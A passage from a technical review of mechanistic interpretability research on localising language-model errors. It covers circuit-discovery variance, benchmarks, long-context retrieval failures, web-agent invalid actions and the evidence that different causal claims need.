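The blog version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* makes a similar point about the word "localisation". It can mean anything from the weak claim that an edit at this place can change the behaviour, which any successful edit proves, to the strong claim that the place is necessary, or even the only one. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires the stronger sense, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without affecting those heads. Wang and Veitch accept that there may be useful meanings in between, but hold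 that none of them applies if a located head is no better than a random one.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream from later components that extract it to produce the answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching select components with large effects on the output, and edits guided by these methods changed a higher proportion of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. Focusing on extraction is reasonable for identifying which components produced the answer, but the paper argues that it makes edits less robust because the lookup components still supply the old fact.

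Similarly, Qwen's layers 75 and 78 are reasonable candidates for the layers that wrote the wrong minus. But changing them would be a poor way to correct determinants, because they also write a minus when it is right. A repair would have to act on whatever makes the model fail to oppose the wrong minus, and the study doesn't locate that cause.

For repair, a small trial intervention may be a better guide than more careful localisation. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested steering on 3,000 questions and statements from nine datasets. They counted an intervention as clean if it moved the intended answer without damaging related knowledge or general abilities. At layer 7 of Qwen3-1.7B, their best direction was clean at one or more strengths in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for a random direction. Measurements of how well a site represented the information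 hardly helped to predict which cases these were. The effect of a very weak intervention at the same site predicted the effects of stronger ones much better, and this also held in three base models on held-out questions. These results all concern the relative probabilities of given answers, so they don't show whether the model would have written the right answer by itself.

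## How much a localisation changes with data and method

Calling a localisation method reliable can mean that it is repeatable or that it is accurate. It is repeatable if it names the same components after a change that shouldn't matter, such as using different examples of the same behaviour. It is accurate if the components it names are responsible for the behaviour. A program that always named layer 5 would be repeatable but usually wrong. If the network does the same work in several places, a method could also name different components each time and still be right.

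Exact activation patching gives the same effect every time for a single failing run and a fixed reference run, because nothing in the calculation is random. Variation arises when researchers combine many runs to find a location that holds for a whole kind of behaviour. Most studies of this variation look for circuits made of connections. They score every connection on every example, average the scores, and keep the connections with the largest averages. The scores usually come from attribution patching, often with integrated gradients.

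### Comparing two circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variation. A circuit can change when researchers draw new examples from the same source or when they reword the prompts. A circuit that matches the model well on average can also match it badly on individual examples.

The usual measure of how similar two circuits are is the Jaccard index:

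Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports a case in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a date range with a later year. Two settings of the same method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections with a Jaccard index of 0.086, so the circuits must have shared 3 of their 35 distinct connections. Because the circuits differed in size, the index couldn't have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger one had contained all of the smaller one. The index is also strict for circuits of equal size, since two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67.

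### New examples and new wording

Méloux and colleagues first examined the scores of single connections in GPT-2 small. Even with exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across examples was about half its average effect. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the average.

Méloux and colleagues repeated their search for circuits on altered datasets, using three small models and three tasks. When they resampled the original examples 100 times, so that some occurred more than once and others not at all, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with reworded prompts, though the last figure covers only two of the tasks. Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than using new examples did. This may be partly because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original's distinct examples.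 The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 in at least 100 resamplings.

Many of these circuits matched the model poorly to begin with. Under resampling, their answers differed from the model's on 44% of inputs on average. In one comparison of settings, the circuits for choosing between two names in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on 69 to 82% of inputs. There is little reason to expect circuits this small and inaccurate to resemble one another.

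Wu and colleagues show that a better scoring method, CEAP, can remove some of the variation between samples. Integrated gradients give every step between the two prompts equal weight, even though the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. CEAP instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps and by 0.1 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 5. Integrated gradients multiply the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1.0 × 3 = 3.0, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. CEAP's score is lower because the activation barely changed in the step with the large gradient. On repeated samples of 1,000 examples, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients and matched the model about equally well.

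Rewording a prompt can greatly change the circuit found. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task in which GPT-2 small has to make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and they overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. This is consistent with the high overlap Méloux and colleagues found for reworded prompts, because they didn't reword this task and they compared circuits from whole datasets, where averaging can hide such a split.

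Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering every way of posing a task may be unattainable. In one case, they made a change based on another example's circuit that was meant to encourage plural verbs, but it encouraged singular ones. Training models to use far fewer weights didn't solve the problem. In those models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks.

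The third kind of variation, between single examples, is largely an artefact of the score, which divides the circuit's effect by the model's:

unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|

Suppose switching between two prompts changes the model's preference by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.50. The gap is 0.30, and the unfaithfulness, which is the gap divided by the model's change, is 0.375. If the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is only 0.20, but the unfaithfulness is 20. Wu and colleagues observed scores this extreme, nearly always where the model's own effect was close to zero. They consider this variation mostly harmless, but someone studying errors should still watch for it, because models often make mistakes where they barely prefer one answer to another.

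### Conclusions that depend on the settings

Circuits could differ in detail and still support the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested this with a view to European rules that require companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions. Those rules raise the question of whether two competent analysts who examine the same model would file compatible statements.

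Mahale studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The study combined options for seven analysis choices, including the scoring method, the form of ablation and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour is located and how spread out it is.

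The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 4%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in many components with an emphasis on the early layers. The next, from 28.5%, placed it in a few components of the late layers. The table shows how often two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements:

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
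| Circuits judged by the same metric | 59.4% |
| All circuits, statement about layers only | 57.3% |
| Circuits of equal size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of equal size, statement about layers only | 38.2% |

Circuit size ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and accounts for much of the disagreement. At equal sizes, the discovered circuits agreed more than random ones, so they carry information. The 27.1% figure understates how often the statements differed for smaller circuits, because it includes the circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same statement. At each size up to 2,000 connections, the statements differed in 34 to 58% of pairs.

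The data mattered much less than the method in this study. Using the same sample of prompts lowered the 73.2% figure by only 0.1 percentage points, and using the same wording lowered it by 0.8. The study covers one small model and one task, but analysts often conclude that an error is "early" or "late", and they rarely report how many reasonable settings would have reversed that conclusion.

### When different circuits do the same work

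Circuits that overlap little may still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of words, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should write D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and extracted three circuits for each. Their method, ACDC, tests connections one by one with exact patches and discards those that hardly matter.

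In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and circuits for different bands by 0.366. The difference is statistically reliable, but it does not necessarily mean that the model handles rare and common words differently, because connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and they recommend repeating it and keeping the connections that most runs select.

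To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The circuits in these networks differed both in what they did and in their connections.

This is a good reason not to treat low overlap as proof of different mechanisms. It doesn't validate the circuits in the other studies, though, because Makou and colleagues compared circuits that could do the task. They report that in models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits built with integrated gradients recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

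Mahale also tested whether the circuits in that study were interchangeable by checking whether they were right on the same prompts. Their agreement was barely above chance. This means little for the smallest circuits, whose 51% accuracy amounts to guessing between the two names. But the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, also showed almost no agreement beyond chance on which prompts they got wrong.

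### When one circuit mixes several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to find one circuit and assume that it contains one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this mistake on purpose. They mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does:

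| Circuit found on | Score on additions | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit has excellent scores, which don't show that it combines two mechanisms. All but 2% of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits.

Even within a single task, a circuit found on one version may not work on another. Rai and colleagues tested this by writing several versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter. Of 136 pairs of versions, the circuits worked in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they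 worked in both directions or only one, with medians of 0.54 and 0.55 respectively.

Rai and colleagues therefore propose dividing the examples before averaging. They score the connections for each example separately, group examples with similar patterns, and search for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other version, the grouping largely separated the two versions, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different versions. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also gave the method the number of versions, which nobody would know for a real collection of errors.

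### Certified stability

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make stability a condition for including a component in a circuit. They run an ordinary search on each of 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, made by deleting each example with probability p. They include a component only if more than a chosen share τ of the searches select it.

With 99.9% confidence, these decisions remain the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

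r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With a threshold τ of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers every possible change to one example, but not to two. For the names task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the connections to reach full accuracy, compared with 30.0% for the ordinary circuit. For completing date ranges, it needed 1.0% instead of 4.0%. Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, so these reductions may be somewhat overstated.

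The certificate covers changes to a limited number of examples, so it covers rewording only if few prompts change. It doesn't cover a change of scoring method or of metric, and the metric made more difference than any other choice in Mahale's study. It also can't show that the stable components are the right ones, because an error repeated in every search would be certified too.

Small collections of errors are especially difficult. At the same threshold, tolerating 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the examples each time, so with 50 failing runs the average subset would contain half an example.

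### Tests against a known circuit

To measure a method's accuracy, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. InterpBench is a collection of networks, each trained to contain a known circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another in the same way for the names task and included it in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They scored each method by how often it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Random guessing should score about 0.5.

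The benchmark's other models developed their circuits in ordinary training, so nobody knows the right answer for them. There, the researchers keep a method's top-ranked connections, replace all the others with their values from a second prompt, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes. One of the resulting scores, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance from full recovery, so 0 is best. These are results for the names task:

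| Method | Ranking of the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

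The best method still ranks a wrong connection above a right one in about a fifth of comparisons. Exact patching comes first in GPT-2 small but last on the known circuit, where it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for it because it is so slow, and that testing connections one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together. The two results come from different networks, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a method can find circuits that closely reproduce one model's right answers and still fail to find the known circuit in another.

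Newer methods have mostly improved the second kind of score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign when the data were resampled. The best distance on the names task is now between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four models, so there is little left to gain. The report lists no results for the new methods on the known circuit.

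In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP, which uses fixed rules for the backward pass, had the lowest distance on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second-lowest on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) tests a method that accounts for interactions between components. Its average distance over twelve combinations of model and task is about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for a rival method, MAttr. However, MAttr did better on the benchmark's other score, the circuit performance ratio.

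Circuits score higher on that ratio if they prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 2.43 on GPT-2 small, so its circuits, averaged over all sizes, preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model. A circuit can do this by leaving out the parts that pull the model towards the wrong name. Someone trying to explain errors needs to keep those parts, so the distance is the more relevant score for that purpose.

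The larger problem is that these tests study correct behaviour. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate. Another part of the benchmark tests methods for finding intermediate results, such as a carried digit, and drops every example that the model gets wrong. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, checks before a search whether the model answers correctly often enough, so a dataset of failures could fail the check. The known circuit in the benchmark also works correctly. A proper test of error localisation would need a network with a fault in a known place, along with the ordinary components that carry its effect to the output.

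### Circuits that leave out the errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested how much this omission matters. They compared the answers of circuits with those of the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. In GPT-2 small, the 26-head circuit for the names task and three automatically found circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuits answered most of the prompts the model gets wrong correctly. They are therefore good explanations of how the model chooses the right name, but poor explanations of its errors.

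The circuits reproduced a smaller share of the model's wrong answers than of its right ones, only partly because errors were rare in the data. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a search on the names task, giving errors half the total weight raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the share of right answers reproduced from 98.7% to 91.0%. Small margins explain another part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins, the gap shrank on many of the science questions but remained on the names task.

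They then searched for what the 26-head circuit was missing. Restoring 63 more combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2 to 75.1%, and lowered the figure for right answers by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of a similar kind did less well, and so did simply shifting the output towards the wrong name. The shift is an important control because in some of their other attempts it reproduced at least as many errors as the repair they were testing. Reproducing a model's errors is therefore necessary but not sufficient for explaining them.

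Failing runs can also be scarce. On the new prompts, GPT-2 small made 225 errors in 26,000 runs. If the standard deviation of a component's effect across examples is half its mean, as Méloux and colleagues found for exact patching, averaging over 100 runs gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. Averaging over five failing runs gives 22%. For gradient estimates whose standard deviation equals their mean, five runs give 45%, which is enough to change which components rank highest.

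Collecting more failures helps only if they have the same origin. In the model that takes both sound and text, for example, the misleading caption began to dominate early in the network in some failures and later in others. Averaging them all would mix at least two patterns, and a component that matters only in the smaller group might fall below the threshold. Splitting the failures first avoids this, but 40 failures in four equal groups leave only ten for each average. With so few, it is safer to patch each failing run exactly, compare the results, and average only the runs that point to the same components.

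## Errors in long inputs and in agents

Most experiments described so far used short prompts and judged a single token of the answer. In a long document, the information a model needs may be thousands of tokens away from the question. An agent, a language model that acts in a loop by clicking, searching or running code, changes its own input with every step. Localisation gave fairly clear results in a long-input task where researchers controlled every token, but mostly failed for an agent on live websites.

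### A value from far back in the prompt

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies procedural hallucinations, errors made even though the prompt fully determines the right answer. In the main task, the prompt sets KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", later sets KEY2 to another, such as "banana", and then asks for KEY1. Stretches of filler, up to 2,048 tokens long, separate these parts. In the main experiments, the filler also contains the competing word twelve times. A harder task sets one key to three words in turn and asks for the first. The answer is always one token from about 50 candidates, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

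Karim and colleagues sort the errors by two margins:

form margin = highest logit of any candidate − highest logit of any other token

value margin = logit of the right value − highest logit of any other candidate

If the form margin is negative, the model writes something that isn't a candidate, such as punctuation. If the form margin is positive and the value margin negative, the model gives a wrong value in the required form. Suppose the correct answer, "apple", scores 7, "banana" 9 and a full stop 8. The form margin is +1 and the value margin is −2, so the model writes "banana". If the full stop scored 10, this would count as an error of form, even though "banana" would still score higher than "apple".

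In the main task, 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were wrong values with 256 tokens of filler, and 98% were with 512. The type of error also depended on the filler: when it was a single repeated token, 99% of the errors at 512 tokens were errors of form. In a version with only one key and a repeated decoy word, the model answered correctly 24% of the time at 256 tokens, although the right value was its highest-scoring candidate in 91% of cases.

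Karim and colleagues then tested whether the right value was still readable when the model gave a wrong one. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, where Qwen2.5-3B is about to write its answer:

| Task and filler length | Model's accuracy on all prompts | Probe on wrong-value errors, middle layer | Probe on wrong-value errors, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
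| Two keys, 256 tokens | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First of three values, 256 tokens | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First of three values, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The middle-layer figures suggest that the value reaches this position late in the network. The only step after the last layer is a fixed comparison of the final vector with the vocabulary, so this vector must often contain the right value in a form that doesn't give it the highest score. However, the 74% comes from the easiest condition. In the other three, the probe fails on most of the errors, so the value may sometimes be missing rather than unused.

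To put a number on information that is present but unused, Karim and colleagues define:

routing efficiency = information about the right value in the output / information about it in the hidden state

They give only lower bounds for both quantities. At 256 tokens, the model's accuracy implies that its choices carry at least 0.45 nats of information. Identifying one of 50 equally likely words takes 3.9 nats. Because 0.45 is a minimum, it can't establish that the model used little of the information it had.

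### What patching adds

For activation patching, Karim and colleagues built about 160 pairs of prompts per model, with the same keys and values in the same positions. One prompt in each pair had random filler and the other had the competing word scattered through it, so only the distraction differed. They patched one attention or MLP block at a time and measured how much of the right value's lead over its competitor was recovered.

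Late attention blocks helped most. The best one closed 36% of the gap in Gemma-2-2b, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B and 18% in Qwen2.5-3B (all instruction-tuned). Several late MLP blocks had negative scores, as low as −20%. Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the right value and late MLP blocks corrupt it.

The claim about the MLP blocks doesn't follow from the scores. A negative score means a block's output from the good run supported the right value less than its output in the failing run did. By the standard Jiang and colleagues applied to attention heads, these blocks were counteracting the error. They may simply reduce support for whichever answer is leading, as some late MLP blocks did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. The search also covered only the last eight layers of each model, so it couldn't have found an earlier source.

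Patching needs a second test because it doesn't show whether an attention head was helping or hurting the right value in the failing run. In Gemma, copying either of two heads' outputs from the good run helped the right value. Switching off head 2 in layer 25 during the failing run raised the right value's lead by 0.51 logits, so that head was promoting the wrong value. Switching off head 3 in layer 22 lowered the lead by 0.32 logits, so that head was supporting the right value, but less strongly than in the good run.

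The largest improvement came from changing the prompt. Karim and colleagues restated the right value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this took Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can therefore perform the last step when the evidence is close. But the value was both repeated and closer to the question, so the result doesn't show how much each change helped. Karim and colleagues describe controls that restate a wrong value or insert an irrelevant statement in the same format, but they don't report the results.

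Restating the value didn't always work. On the harder task with 2,048 tokens, Llama's accuracy rose only from 0 to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to errors of form, but the right value still scored an average of 1.35 logits below the highest-scoring wrong candidate, so making the model answer in the right form would probably not have been enough.

*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) reports a similar success with models that have to remember sounds from earlier in a conversation. Replacing one deep-layer state at the answer position with the state from a successful trial corrected most failures. But the successful trial had the same right answer, so the patch may simply have carried the answer over.

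### An agent that invents parts of web pages

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on real websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, up to three earlier steps, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions. The model had to write a sentence of reasoning and then choose an action from the list. In 300 episodes it produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them named page elements that weren't in the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed.

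The invented elements often had names such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The logit lens showed the model settling on these words in the last quarter of its 28 layers, often after passing through the Chinese word for "search". Aghzal and colleagues think the model commits to a strategy that is sensible in general but doesn't fit the page.

They looked for the components responsible by multiplying one MLP block's output by ten or adding noise to one attention head during valid actions. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but the results were mostly malformed strings, not plausible search boxes. The changes had evidently damaged the model without reproducing its usual error. Aghzal and colleagues then changed several components at once, in more than 40 combinations, and separately steered along the direction of a probe trained to predict invalid actions. They steered at the start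 of the field that names the page element:

| Change | Invalid actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Triple all heads in layer 22, halve the MLP blocks in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, but also triple all heads in layer 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Steer at layer 17, strength 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| Steer at layer 17, strength 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steer at layer 17, strength 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
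| Steer at layer 17, strength 40, with a reformatted action list | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The first row shows the best result from changing components. Valid actions are about twice as common as invalid ones, so in 1,000 actions that change would fix about 29 and break about 16, while steering at strength 40 would fix about 278 and break about 47. An action counts as fixed if its replacement is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

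For the last row, Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON, a common data format, to a numbered list. The direction still fixed more than half of the errors, but its success rate fell by about a third. The percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 errors fixed in the original format and 18 of 31 in the new one, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The direction seems to depend partly on how the prompt presents the actions. Aghzal and colleagues don't compare it with random directions of the same strength, and they point out that successful steering doesn't identify the components or inputs behind the error.

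### Three assumptions that agents strain

Aghzal and colleagues argue that the usual methods rely on assumptions that agents violate. One is *localisability*, the assumption that a small set of components and input positions within one step accounts for a behaviour consistently across examples. They tested it with causal tracing on steps where the model wrote "Search". Adding noise to the list of actions lowered that word's probability to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. Restoring the residual stream at the last layer brought back 0.36, but restoring any single attention or MLP block brought back less than 0.08.

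They take this as a sign that the computation is spread across many components. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because restoring the last layer at the position that produces the word practically restores the output. The 0.36 measures how much the noise removed, so it doesn't show where the error arose. Restoring single blocks also had almost no effect in Meng and colleagues' work on facts.

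The evidence about input positions is stronger. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could copy its name from the record of earlier actions. In those steps, corrupting the list of actions did not change the agent's choice. An average over all steps would therefore mix steps that rely on different sources of information.

*Stationarity* is the assumption that the comparison run stays comparable. This is hard to satisfy with agents because the prompt grows and the web page changes after every action, and valid and invalid actions usually come from different pages and tasks. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matched pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen and rerunning the step, but this produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases. One step later, the agent chose the same element in both runs in 28% of pairs, and the two runs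 were often on quite different pages.

Although the runs diverge later, the researchers could still compare them at the step where they removed the action. They could keep the 38% of pairs with the right contrast and patch only at that step. But the reference run's answer is the action removed from the failing run's list, so a patch that restored it would produce another invalid action. These pairs might help explain how the model reads the list, but they can't test a correction.

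*Temporal locality* is the assumption that the decision happens when the error appears. Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe on the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one step that led to an invalid action and one that led to a valid action, the probe would rank them correctly 80% of the time. They interpret this as an early commitment to the invalid action. The probe might instead be detecting pages or tasks on which such errors are common. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, probes predicted almost perfectly whether a model would ask an unnecessary question, but for Qwen2.5-3B, a classifier that used only the content of the prompt did nearly as well.

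Steering at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5% of the web agent's errors, about half as many as steering at the later position. An invalid action may therefore be only partly determined before the model starts writing.

An error can also begin several steps before it becomes visible. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step related to the failure, and searches for it using the internal states of a model that reads the record of the run. If that model is not the one that acted, the method locates the step but nothing inside the agent's network. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that one to three steps determined the wrong outcome in a large fraction of failed runs. A failure can therefore depend on only a few steps, even if many components of the network contribute at each one.

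### Spread through the network, or hard to find?

The web agents' errors may come from many components at once, or from a small set that the available methods can't find. Studies of agents under more controlled conditions help distinguish between these explanations, although they examine simpler decisions.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, compared long agent prompts that differ only in one verb. Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function and answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs that showed this contrast. Copying the residual stream at the last position into layer 24 restored the tool call in every held-out pair. Across seven models, the same procedure worked in 93.5 to 100% of pairs.

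The average difference between the paired states gave a direction that also worked, though less reliably, in simulated customer-support conversations of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it caused a call in 70.0% of steps that otherwise had none. A random direction changed at most 1.5%.

The components behind this direction were much harder to identify. Copying the outputs of 18 selected components restored the whole signal, but random sets of the same size restored 98% of it. In a separate search, Gong and colleagues needed 100,000 connections to recover 81% of the contrast. The decision is therefore compact in the residual stream but spread across many components, which is possible because the residual stream is the sum of their outputs. This also matches the web agent results, where steering one direction worked far better than changing selected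 heads and MLP blocks.

*Human Interventions as Labels* found that a similarly compact change could control models' behavior in a small simulated workspace. Each pair of prompts contains the same request, but the items in the workspace make it clear in one prompt and ambiguous in the other. Changing one direction at a single depth worked in five model families, not just Phi-4, turning 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions. The best depth ranged from 55 to 81% of the way through the network. Only five of 13 candidate families both made the error and avoided it often enough for a comparison, and the study doesn't test natural agent runs.

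In four of those families, the models represented the request as clear and asked anyway. Changing this representation had almost no effect in the two families where the researchers tried it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that, in late layers, the direction for whether a tool is necessary is nearly perpendicular to the direction for whether the model calls one. As in Karim and colleagues' task, the relevant information is readable, but the output doesn't follow it.

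Real failures rarely come with such well-matched pairs of prompts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a second prompt by tracing the logit difference between a wrong token and a better one. They kept only failures where replacing the wrong token corrected the model's subsequent output and where the model had scored the wrong token clearly higher than the better one. Of 300 failed agent runs, averaging 12,374 tokens of input, 17.0% qualified. Length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because only 20.8% qualified on an instruction-following test with prompts of about 54 tokens.

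The tests on the web agent did not find a few responsible components, but this is weak evidence that none exist because the tests were crude and had no suitable reference run. Better pairs of runs may still not narrow the error to a few components, since Gong and colleagues had nearly ideal pairs and found many interchangeable components. A stronger test would save each web page, replay a single failed step with small changes to the prompt until the agent chose an available action, and patch between the failed and successful runs.

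Some agent errors originate outside the network. In an early experiment for *Human Interventions as Labels*, three models asked a legitimate question, received the answer, and then asked again in 45 to 67% of episodes. The program running the agent hadn't included the model's own question in the next prompt. Including it eliminated the repetition in both models that the researchers retested. It makes sense to check the agent's prompts before searching the network's layers, because checking them takes far less work.

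## What a location leaves open about the cause

When researchers report that an attention head or a layer is responsible for an error, they may mean several things, which need different evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. The lowest rung is association: does A go along with B? Next comes intervention: does changing A change B? The highest rung is the counterfactual: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B? Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a further requirement, since several parts could pass the same test. For errors, these distinctions give five claims, from weakest to strongest:

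| Claim about a component | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the error | Its activation predicts the error on new examples | Something earlier may cause both |
| Changing it changes the output | An intervention that works better than its controls | Whether the original error came through it |
| It normally carries the error | Tests in both directions on the same input, with a statement of what else stays fixed | Whether other parts carry it too |
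| It is the only such part | A search through a defined set of alternatives | What it computes |
| Its computation is known | Correct predictions for new inputs and new interventions | Why training produced it |

Activation patching alone gets as far as the second row. It is rarely possible to reach the fourth row, because circuits with little overlap can perform the same function. The fifth row can be far from the others. For example, the sign-error study identified layers that write the wrong minus sign but did not explain why nothing counteracted them.

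Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a single failing run by switching off random sampling, rerunning the same input with one activation changed, and comparing the outcomes. For such cases, Joshi and colleagues seem too strict in considering counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without additional controlled data. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, because the result can depend on whether later components are frozen or allowed to compensate for the change. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching amounts to a true counterfactual as open.

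Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, though the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

### Questions that take two steps

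Even when an error on a two-step question has been located accurately, much about its cause can remain unclear. A model may correctly name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, yet wrongly complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" when it has to answer immediately, without writing out the first step. Lennon is the bridge entity, the result of the first step that the second step depends on.

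Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, collected failures of this kind from six Llama and Pythia models, between 202 and 595 per model. In every case, the model answered each step correctly when it was asked separately. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as writing "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is".

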